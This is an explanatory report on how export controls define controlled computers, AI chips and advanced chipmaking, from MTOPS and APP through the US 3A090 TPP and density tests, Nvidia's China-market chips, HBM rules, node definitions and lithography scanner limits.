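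Even the lower bound was partly a forecast. Officials justified the 2002 increase by claiming that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. When GAO asked ten companies, only one had such a machine, and Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had not gone beyond 16 processors, as IT World Canada reported. An agency that wants its limit to last has to predict the market, and the companies with the best information usually want a higher limit.

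These criticisms do not mean that the old limits would have worked. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had already called the whole system ineffective because it controlled individual machines. A foreign laboratory could buy many computers that were each below the limit and link them into a cluster that exceeded it, without any exporter breaking the law or any shipment looking unusual. GAO also judged MTOPS an outdated and invalid way to decide which computers need a licence, and recommended that a panel of experts examine the alternatives.

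Clustering makes the lower bound harder to define. If buyers can get any number of small computers, the fastest system they can assemble depends on their budget, their engineers and the network between the machines. A single MTOPS figure also could not show how a cluster's performance varies with the type of work. For work that divides easily into separate pieces, a cluster of cheap machines may be nearly as good as a supercomputer with the same total speed, but when processors must constantly exchange results, the cluster wastes much of its nominal speed.

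The President's 2001 report recognised that clustering would make high-performance computing increasingly available abroad. The administration argued for higher limits on the grounds that the existing control no longer denied other countries much. GAO agreed about the trend but wanted officials first to work out what adversaries would gain and whether another safeguard could replace the limit.

### Weighted teraflops

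In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments assessed the government's own computing needs and ran benchmark tests. With the State and Commerce Departments, they concluded that MTOPS no longer met national security objectives. Wassenaar's members agreed on a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in December 2005, and BIS adopted it on 24 April 2006. The formula is:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of weight × peak 64-bit speed

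The speed is measured in teraflops (trillions of FLOP per second), and the weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor applies one instruction to a row of numbers at once, and in 2006 such processors were typical of expensive scientific computers. A computer with ordinary processors therefore reached the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops at a peak speed of 2.5 teraflops, and a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops.

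APP corrected two faults that BIS saw in CTP. CTP rated collections of cheap processors as roughly equal to vector supercomputers, even though BIS considered the latter far more important to national security. It also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which overstated the scientific ability of machines with cheap processors by up to a factor of two. APP ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. It is also easier to calculate because it relies on figures the industry already used.

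Officials had considered other measures since 1999, including a count of processors. Others would have included the speed of memory or of the connections between processors, which affect how much of its peak speed a computer can use. BIS reports that every alternative either raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to disclose more confidential data. A score that described performance better would have been harder for exporters to calculate, so governments chose two rough weights. BIS called the 0.3 weight an approximation, based on how ordinary machines had performed compared with vector machines across a range of applications.

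APP did not solve the problem of clusters. When BIS explained the 0.75 WT limit, it pointed to Chinese clusters of ordinary computers that were already among the world's 500 fastest systems. It accepted that such systems could not be controlled and concentrated on specialised machines that few companies made. This was a sensible use of the Stanford test, since a limit on commodity hardware would have been below the lower bound. However, this choice tied the formula to the kinds of computer that mattered in 2005.

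Members also had to keep revising the limit. Wassenaar set a lower limit of 0.04 WT for the know-how to design and build computers, based on manufacturers' projections, two years ahead, of the chips they would be producing by the end of 2007. By early 2023 the limit for computers themselves had reached 29 WT, and the 32-socket servers that banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories wanted for large databases were approaching it. Members therefore raised it to 70 WT, which they expected to be enough for "a few years' growth", according to BIS.

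They had agreed on that increase in December 2021, but it took effect in the United States only 15 months later. The last 60 days of the delay came from a 1997 law that requires a report to Congress before the limit changes. BIS predicted that the number of licence applications would not change, because the new limit only kept pace with the market. If that was right, the new limit restricted about the same share of trade as the old one, even though it was more than twice as high.

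APP is poorly suited to AI because it ignores operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which AI programs mostly use. By Nvidia's figures, an H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so even at the higher weight it scores about 60 WT, and a computer with only one would stay below the limit. A server with eight would exceed it, but the score would reflect 64-bit arithmetic, which is meant for scientific simulation. BIS had once stopped counting short numbers because they inflated scores, but it counted them again, through TPP, when it wrote its AI chip rules, because it had a different danger in mind.

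### AI chips and the consensus rule

Wassenaar has no common entry for AI chips to match the US entry 3A090. At the plenary of 3–4 December 2025, members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The chair did not mention AI chips in the summary of the meeting. The next plenary is due in December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth year.

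Russia is an obvious obstacle because it is a member and can veto any entry. It is also in Country Group D:5, so adopting a proposal modelled on the US rules would require it to endorse controls aimed partly at itself. But its veto has not stopped all work, as the 2025 changes show. Members do not publish their negotiations, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone formally proposed an AI chip entry, or whether other governments with exporters to protect would also have opposed it.

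States that agree can avoid the veto by putting the same item on their national lists. The United States encouraged this in September 2024, when BIS announced worldwide controls on quantum computers, tools for making advanced chips, the technology for a new transistor design called gate-all-around, and metal 3D printing. An accompanying licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, lets an American company export a covered item without a licence to a country that has an equivalent control on it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items.

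This arrangement performs some of Wassenaar's functions without a plenary. A government that adopts the control gets easier access to American goods, and one that refuses cannot stop the others. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) shows how such controls can fit beside the common ones, because it includes a separate national dual-use list as well as the long list that Britain shares with the EU's system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment to the EU's own list.

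Parallel controls are quicker to start than a Wassenaar entry but harder to keep identical. Each government has its own procedure for changing a limit, and no annual meeting obliges them to change it together. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* states that even a common text may take effect on different dates in different member countries. If one country raises a limit a year before its neighbour, its companies can sell a product that the neighbour's companies still need a licence to export, while companies in countries outside the group can sell it throughout.

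For AI chips, the United States depends less on other countries having matching lists because its rules also cover many foreign-made chips, but it still needs other governments to notice and stop resale. In its rule of 19 November 2026, BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond by restricting their exports to the United States, adding licence requirements for chips, or lowering their status in the US export control system. The 2024 exception had instead offered easier trade to countries that adopted a control.

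## Defining an AI chip by performance

Wassenaar's members have no common entry for AI chips, so the US entry 3A090 is the closest thing to an established legal definition of an AI chip. It uses two numbers, Total Processing Performance (TPP) and performance density, which an exporter can calculate from a chip's data sheet and physical size. BIS has changed its approach three times since October 2022, twice after Nvidia adapted its chips to fall just outside the existing test.

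### Two formulas

TPP is a measure of peak speed at the arithmetic that AI programs do most. The basic step is a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). MacTOPS is the number of these steps that a chip can do per second, in trillions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which contains the full text of the entry, gives this formula:

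TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

The TPP formula includes a 2 because the industry conventionally counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations. Data sheets usually follow the same convention, so an exporter can calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800.

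The formula includes bit length because halving it usually doubles a chip's speed, according to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The chip in the example would do 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and its TPP would still be 4,800. If BIS had limited only operations per second, it would have needed a separate limit for every number format.

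Some chips more than double their speed when the bit length is halved, so their score rises. A chip's TPP is its highest score at any bit length. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 36,000, and 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations, for a score of 56,000. Its TPP is therefore 56,000, even for a buyer whose programs need 8-bit precision. When a chip multiplies numbers of different lengths, the score is based on the longer one.

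The formula leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that Nvidia has built into many of its chips since 2020. If at least two of every four consecutive numbers in a calculation are zero, the chip can skip the zeros and roughly double its peak speed. Few programs benefit unless developers have prepared the model to fit this pattern. Counting sparsity would double nearly every recent Nvidia score, but the doubled score would be a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. Sales brochures often feature the doubled figure, so exporters have to check which figure they are using. If developers come to use the pattern routinely, TPP will understate what these chips can do by up to half.

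Total processing performance (TPP) is a theoretical maximum. The rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so nobody has to agree on a test program or run one. Two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently in practice, depending on their software and how fast data reaches the processor.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and an AI chip may contain several. The applicable area includes only dies that process data rather than store it (logic dies) and that have non-planar transistors. These transistors stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat on it, and chipmakers use them in their more advanced processes. Without this restriction, a designer could lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process to the package. The whole area of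 an eligible die counts, including any circuits that the manufacturer has switched off.

### Classifying the A100, H100 and H20

Entry 3A090 has two paragraphs for processors, each with two alternative tests.

| Test | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
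| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Morrison Foerster's list of the changes BIS made on 19 November 2026 includes no changes to these thresholds. Chips below 4,800 TPP are exempt if their makers do not design or market them for data centres, which excludes many gaming cards from the controls. Paragraph b is less strict than paragraph a. Under the 2025 text, exporters could use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing to ship data-centre chips in paragraph b, but not those in paragraph a.

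Nvidia's published speeds, without sparsity, and die sizes give the following results for three of its chips.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.04 | 3A090.a, by both tests |
| H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3A090.a, by both tests |
| H20 (2024) | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.91 | Neither paragraph |

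The A100 exceeds the TPP limit by 4 per cent and the density limit by 2 per cent, so BIS appears to have set both limits to catch it. The H100's TPP and density are each more than three times the limit. The H20's TPP is 32 points too low for b.1 and its density is below the 3.2 required for b.2, so it was probably designed to fall outside both.

### October 2022: speed and connections

The first version of the entry, released on 7 October 2022, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its processing power had to reach 4,800 on the scale that BIS later named TPP, and its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total. The A100's main link carries 600 GB/s and the H100's carries 900.

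The second condition measured how well a chip suits the large clusters that developers use for training, where slow links leave processors waiting for one another's results. It also exempted fast chips poorly suited to this work.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. The A800's main link carries 400 GB/s. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the silicon was basically identical to that of the restricted chips, but with slower connections and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. AI programs hardly use 64-bit arithmetic, so H800 buyers lost little from that change.

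The table shows how long each redesign took and how long BIS then took to restrict it. All intervals run from the release of the rule that the chip was made to avoid.

| Rule released | Chip made for China | Chip becomes public | BIS restricts the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | A800 | 7 November 2022 (31 days) | 17 October 2023 (375 days) |
| 7 October 2022 | H800 | 21 March 2023 (165 days) | 17 October 2023 (375 days) |
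| 17 October 2023 | H20 | 9 November 2023 (23 days) | 9 April 2025 (540 days) |

Designing a new chip takes years, but Nvidia only had to restrict features of chips it already made. It also had some warning of the first rule, because the government sent it a letter in August 2022 requiring licences for the A100 and H100. The press reported the H20's specifications eight days before the rule it was built to satisfy took effect, although customers could not order the chip until early 2024.

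The 2022 test was easy to escape because it covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia could reduce a chip's connection speed and keep all its processing power, and customers could partly make up for the slower connections with better software. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work to reduce the effect of their slower links. The limit so made training less convenient for a skilled buyer but did not prevent it.

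### October 2023: performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the interconnect condition and introduced the present two paragraphs in a rule released on 17 October 2023. Under the new rule, the A800 and H800 were covered by their TPP alone. BIS said it had worked extensively on the new parameters with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. Companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and BIS rewrote the entry partly to simplify the calculations.

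Companies had also asked for more time before new rules took effect. BIS set a 30-day delay for most provisions, arguing that a longer one would give buyers in China time to stockpile. It said a six-month delay in 2022 would have let them acquire key chipmaking machines and parts for future supercomputers.

The entry includes a performance density test because buyers can assemble a powerful system from many small chips. Suppose a designer cuts an H100 into four equal pieces and sells each as a separate chip. Each piece has a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800, but its area is also a quarter of the original, so its density is still 19.4 and test a.2 covers it. That test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If the designer cuts the H100 into ten equal pieces, each has a TPP of 1,582 and falls outside the entry, however dense it is. BIS needed a lower limit because many ordinary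 products contain small, efficient processors.

Density is also a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. An older manufacturing process fits less computing power into each square millimetre, so a chip of the same speed has to be larger and usually costs more to make and run. A designer can stay under the density limits by making the chip larger and accepting the higher costs.

Nvidia built the H20 on the H100's die and switched off much of the arithmetic circuitry. The idle circuitry still counts towards the die area, so switching it off lowered the chip's performance density. With the same processing power on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the density would have reached 3.2 and test b.2 would have covered the chip. To exceed a TPP of 2,400 without being covered by b.1, the chip would have needed a die of more than 1,500 square millimetres, nearly twice the area of the H100's.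 The H20 therefore has almost as much processing power as the rule allowed for a die of its size.

### What the H20 kept

The 2023 rule dropped the earlier test for connection speed and had no test for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. The H20 has the same 900 GB/s link as the H100. By Nvidia's figures, the H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the standard H100.

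Memory bandwidth matters most in inference. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a standard model has to read almost all of its weights from memory for each token. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 could therefore produce text faster than the H100 for a single user, although it has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

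This advantage shrinks when a provider serves many users together. The chip can then read the weights once and use them for all of those users, so the speed of its arithmetic becomes the limit. Arithmetic speed is also the limit in training and in the first stage of inference, when the model processes a long question or document. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100's peak arithmetic speed. Even so, the H20 was a capable chip for running finished models, and Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales in the quarter when the government restricted it.

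In *Part III* of a study of security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) hold that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still feasible. On that view, one can argue that the 2023 definition covered the relevant chips and left smuggling as the main way around the controls. This is a reasonable description of the market for training chips, since companies in China could no longer buy H100s legally and the H20 was a poor substitute. But it is wrong for inference, where the H20 was highly capable and Chinese companies could order it directly from Nvidia.

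Training and inference also overlap more than the 2023 parameters imply. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model generates large numbers of answers, and the developer's software scores them and adjusts the weights based on the scores. Generating those answers is inference, so fast memory helps with this part of training too. Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments should monitor and renegotiate thresholds. The history of the H20 supports that argument better than it supports the claim that the 2023 definition was sufficient.

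### High-bandwidth memory as a listed item

BIS began controlling memory before it restricted the H20. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, to the control list. In most data-centre AI chips, these stacks sit beside the processor, which can read them quickly through a very wide connection.

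Paragraph 3A090.c covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The exporter divides the bandwidth by the area of the stack, or by the area of the package if the stack is inside one. A stack that occupies 100 square millimetres is listed if its bandwidth exceeds 200 GB/s. A density limit prevents a seller from complying by dividing the same memory into smaller units, which a limit on total bandwidth would allow. The definition also covers memory that does not follow the industry's published HBM standards.

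The entry affects companies that make their own AI chips more than those that buy finished ones. A Chinese chip designer may be able to get a processor made in China but still need foreign memory for it. Under the 2025 text, exporters needed a licence on this ground only for Macau and the countries in Group D:5, and a licence exception allowed some sales even there. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that exports of HBM2, an older generation, generally seem to be permitted, while exports of HBM2e and later generations are generally restricted. They also report that Chinese memory producers already make HBM2 and had announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026. The restriction would be much less effective if those producers could make the newer generations in large quantities.

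Paragraph c does not cover HBM inside a package whose main function is processing, so it did not restrict the H20, which carried 96 gigabytes of HBM. A Chinese company could buy HBM attached to an Nvidia processor, but needed a licence to import similar memory for its own processor. The exemption makes sense as classification, because paragraphs a and b already deal with processors, but neither had a test for memory. BIS anticipated that sellers might permanently attach HBM to a small logic chip that only controls the memory and call the package a processor, so the entry expressly covers that arrangement.

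### The April 2025 letter

On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes that month's measures as new restrictions on "certain companies' AI chips".

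The letter restored interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, which BIS had dropped from the public list in 2023, and added memory bandwidth for complete chips, which the list had left out. But BIS did not add either criterion to 3A090, so the H20 still fits neither paragraph a nor paragraph b.

The letter avoided the risk of covering unrelated chips with fast memory, but a designer at another company could not have known in advance which combination of memory and connections would require a licence. Within months, in the summer of 2025, the government changed its position and agreed to license sales of the H20 to China.

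### The January 2026 review band

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, officials review applications case by case for a band of chips, which must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is one form of it.

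The manufacturers' specifications explain these numbers.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The MI325X is within half a per cent of the TPP limit. Officials seem to have started with particular products and then set the parameters to fit them, as with the A100 in 2022, but this time to let the products through. The H200's memory is 43 per cent faster than the H100's, but the two chips have the same TPP, so TPP alone gives officials no reason to treat them differently.

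BIS defined total DRAM bandwidth to prevent some simple evasions. The total covers memory both inside the chip's package and beside it, whatever technology the designer uses. If the processor reaches some of its memory through the same connections that link it to other chips, the designer may exclude that bandwidth only by counting it as interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, so BIS can learn how well the chips would work in a cluster, but the band sets no upper limit on it that BIS could use to refuse them.

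Other conditions make redesigning a chip for China much less attractive than before. BIS described the policy as covering chips that were already commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. An applicant must also show that the total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP of that product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If those customers have received 100,000 units of a chip, China and Macau can receive at most 50,000. A chip like the H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export, has few or no American sales, so few or none could be exported under this limit. The applicant must also explain any change in the product's specifications since its launch.

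This is harder to evade by redesigning a chip than any of the earlier technical limits, because it ties the export to a market rather than describing the chip more precisely. An engineer can't get around it by switching off circuits. However, an exporter can't tell from a data sheet alone whether a chip qualifies.

The rule requires a laboratory to check the data sheet by confirming the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory may test a representative sample instead of every chip. It must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. The applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.

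Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. If a company ships the same chip to China from another country, officials still presume denial. Since factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, a manufacturer has to bring them into the United States before it can send them to China under this policy. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the government also raised import tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. The government can thus use one technical description both to decide on licences and to set a tax.

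BIS expected the new policy to bring about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal.

### Measuring the gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated how much each version of the rules limited buyers in restricted countries. They collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025, mostly from Nvidia's own documents, and inferred some missing values. They then determined which chips each version covered. For every year, they compared the highest TPP that Nvidia offered in the United States with the highest it could export. The results for 2025 are as follows.

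| Rules | Best exportable Nvidia chip | Gap to the B300 in TPP |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | 3.54 times |
| 2025 text | H20 | 23.6 times |
| 2025 text, with the H200 approved | H200 | 3.54 times |

The first and last gaps are identical because the H800 and H200 have the same peak arithmetic performance. Measured by TPP, the H200 decision returned buyers in China to where the 2022 rule would have left them. The 2025 text limits them to a level that Nvidia's best chips had surpassed by 2020, the year it released the A100.

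The TPP ratio of 23.6 between the B300 and the H20 is based on the B300's exceptional speed at 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the ratio would be about 15. The B300 has only twice the H20's memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 gives 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. For a company that wants to run models rather than train them, the H20 was much closer to the best American chips than it was in TPP.

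The comparison also holds only if the controls work and nobody outside their reach sells an equivalent chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last, and point to Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from rivals during the industrial revolution. That is a single old case involving machines that skilled workers could copy, so it is weak evidence for how many years a chip restriction might gain.

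Their evidence on current production is more useful. They describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best AI chip then made in China, but they also cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent by 2027. Specifications alone would support the old argument about foreign availability, but on this estimate China could match the chip's performance long before it could match Nvidia's output.

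## Defining advanced fabrication by technology node

China's factories limit how many AI chips it can make for itself, so US rules restrict chipmaking as well as chips. BIS decides which factories to restrict mainly by technology node, the label for a generation of chip manufacturing, such as "7 nm". Since January 2025, it has also used the node to stop foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, from producing restricted AI chips for customers that misdescribe the chips.

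### What a node name means

A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. Node names once referred to a physical dimension of the chip, such as the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off. From the 1990s the names gradually stopped matching the dimensions. Manufacturers kept choosing a smaller number for each generation, although improvements increasingly came from changes other than shrinking, such as new transistor shapes. In a typical 7 nm process, the gates repeat every 50 to 60 nm and the finest wires about every 40 nm. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7" to bring its labels closer to those of its competitors.

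BIS used node names in its October 2022 rule without defining them. One company objected that the term has no consistent technical meaning, and that factories can find ways to make smaller features than their machines were designed for. BIS agreed in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It kept the names but tied them to the "Node Range" figure in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast of chip technology.

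A manufacturer therefore can't escape the rule by renaming its process, because the labels in the 2016 figure are fixed. But the roadmap is a forecast, and real processes don't match its dimensions exactly. That mismatch caused problems for BIS when it defined advanced memory.

### Logic, storage and memory

The regulations define an "advanced-node integrated circuit" separately for three kinds of chip. The table gives the tests as BIS (2025) revised them in its January 2025 rule. A chip qualifies if it meets any one of the tests for its kind.

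| Kind of chip | Tests |
|---|---|
| Logic, which processes data | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nm or smaller |
| NAND, which stores data without power | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM, or working memory | A memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres (µm²), more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

For logic chips, the test for non-planar transistors avoids much of the trouble with node names, because an engineer with an electron microscope can see whether the transistors stand up from the silicon, whatever the process is called. Most companies introduced such transistors at 16 or 14 nm, so the two logic tests usually cover the same processes. An exception is Intel's 22 nm process of 2012, which is covered only because its transistors are non-planar.

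NAND manufacturers stack memory cells in layers, which an engineer can count in a cross-section. One company told BIS that there was no security reason to restrict NAND factories because anyone could buy the product on the open market. BIS replied that it had set the limit at 128 layers to separate easily available chips from those that concerned it. Under this old argument about foreign availability, a layer limit becomes outdated as chips with more layers become easy to buy. Leading manufacturers have since passed 300 layers.

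BIS uses the term "advanced-node integrated circuit" in end-use controls, which restrict supplies to the factories that make such chips, and not as an entry on the control list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its product will help to develop or produce chips at a facility in China that produces advanced-node chips. A facility here means a building, since one site may have several production lines at different nodes, so a supplier may need a licence to sell a machine to one building but not to another on the same site. The rule does not cover buildings where companies only develop chips, because BIS did not want to catch firms that design consumer products and have them made elsewhere. It also excludes packaging and final testing that do not change a chip's technology level.

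Suppliers often do not know what a Chinese factory makes, especially if they sell through distributors. Several asked BIS to publish a list of these factories. BIS said it also generally preferred to name companies on its Entity List, a public list of foreign parties that need special licences, but that such a list would not be complete. If a supplier of listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology knows that its product will be used to make chips in China but cannot find out the node, it needs a licence. BIS added that Chinese companies that are open about their capabilities would be less affected by this provision. Companies warned in response to the 2022 version that suppliers would abandon lawful sales rather than risk a mistake, and BIS accepted that this might happen for a while.

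### How the DRAM test changed

In October 2022, BIS defined advanced DRAM by a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next. A company pointed out that BIS had not explained how to measure half-pitch in a memory chip, so BIS added a method in 2023. In December 2024, BIS replaced half-pitch with two measurable quantities, and it revised both in January 2025.

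| Rule | Cell area | Memory density | Through-silicon vias |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No test (half-pitch of 18 nm or less) | No test | No test |
| December 2024 | Under 0.0019 µm² | Over 0.288 gigabits per mm² | No test |
| January 2025 | Under 0.0026 µm² | Over 0.20 gigabits per mm² | Over 3,000 per die |

The December figures came from the industry roadmap, which gives 18 nm DRAM a cell area of 0.00194 µm². This is the area of an ideal cell in the usual layout, which occupies six squares with sides equal to the half-pitch (6 × 18² = 1,944 nm²). Cells in real products are larger. BIS found that manufacturers were making DRAM equivalent to the 18 nm generation that did not meet the roadmap's figures, so it changed both limits to match actual production. For an ideal cell, the new area limit corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm.

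BIS called this a clarification of what it had always meant, but acknowledged that the change covered factories the December definition had left out. A 16-gigabit die counted as advanced under the December density limit if it was smaller than about 56 square millimetres, and counts under the January limit if it is smaller than 80. The December figures lasted 45 days from their release. A definition based on physical measurements is better than one based on a node name only if officials take the measurements from products.

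The third DRAM test covers chips for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which uses through-silicon vias, vertical wires that pass through a die, to connect stacked dies. HBM needs thousands of these vias, so a count above 3,000 identifies a die built for stacking even if its cells are fairly large. The density test also applies to stacks. The exporter divides a stack's total capacity by its footprint area, so four stacked dies with 0.06 gigabits per square millimetre each have a combined density of 0.24, which is above the limit even though each die alone is far below it.

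### The machines that print the patterns

To restrict chipmaking machines, BIS has to describe the machine itself, often before anyone knows what a factory will make with it. The most important are lithography scanners, which project a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The list covers them without any further test because it includes every scanner with a wavelength below 193 nm. The older deep ultraviolet scanners use 193 nm light, and factories use them for both old and new chips. For these, the entry sets a limit of 45 nm on the "minimum resolvable feature size", calculated as follows:

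minimum resolvable feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The best lenses that work in air reach about 0.93. Immersion scanners have a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the figure to 1.35. K stands for everything else that affects the result, including the shape of the light beam and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A factory can improve K on the same machine with better technique, so officials have to choose a value.

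| Scanner with 193 nm light | K = 0.35 | K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens in air, aperture 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| Immersion, aperture 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |

With a K of 0.35, neither immersion scanners nor dry scanners, whose lenses work in air, would meet the 45 nm test. Both the 2023 and the January 2025 texts use 0.25, which brings immersion scanners within the limit but not dry ones. The choice of K therefore determines whether the entry covers immersion scanners, even with the limit fixed at 45 nm. A value of 0.25 is also the theoretical minimum for printing evenly spaced lines in a single exposure, so BIS rates a scanner by the best result physics allows, much as it rates a chip by its theoretical peak speed.

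A factory can print still finer patterns by exposing the wafer more than once, a technique called multipatterning. In its simplest form, the second exposure places new lines in the gaps between the first ones, and the chip may fail if the new lines are a few nanometres off. The formula does not cover multipatterning, so the entry has a second condition based on "dedicated chuck overlay", a measure of how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern with one that it has already printed.

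The 2023 rule had two bands for overlay: 1.50 nm or less, and more than 1.50 nm up to 2.4 nm. The first band contains the newer immersion scanners made by the Dutch company ASML, and the second contains its older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. US rules normally cover a foreign-made machine only if American parts exceed a set share of its value. For second-band scanners going to advanced-node production, BIS reduced that share to zero, so a single American part could bring a scanner under US rules unless the country of export had put the machine on its own control list.

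By January 2025, BIS had moved the second band to a separate entry, 3B993. It had also begun to list equipment for upgrading scanners that a factory already owned, either by improving both the resolution and the overlay of an immersion scanner enough to meet the limits or by raising a covered scanner's output by more than 1 per cent. BIS also listed design software for chips that need multipatterning.

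Other machines are harder to describe without also covering ordinary ones. In 2022 BIS listed equipment that deposits a thin layer of cobalt on copper wires, and a company pointed out that factories had used the same equipment for more than a decade to make much older chips, such as those at 65 nm. BIS removed that entry. In several others it replaced "capable of" with "designed for", because a machine designed for old chips can sometimes make new ones. This change reduces the number of machines controlled unintentionally, but it makes the test depend on the maker's intent rather than the machine's capability.

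### SMIC's 7 nm chips

The node limit was meant to restrict China's ability to make advanced chips at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in December 2024 that domestic production would give China another way to get AI chips for weapons design, military modernisation and surveillance. The best test of whether the limit works is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry.

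SMIC began volume production of 14 nm chips in late 2019, three years before BIS adopted 16/14 nm as its limit. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for licenses to export items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. The Dutch government did not let ASML sell EUV scanners to China, so SMIC had none. But SMIC could still buy immersion scanners, which were not uniquely required for 10 nm chips because factories also use them to make chips at much older nodes.

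In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights reported finding a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. SMIC had evidently reached that node before the October 2022 rule. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made with an improved 7 nm-class process.

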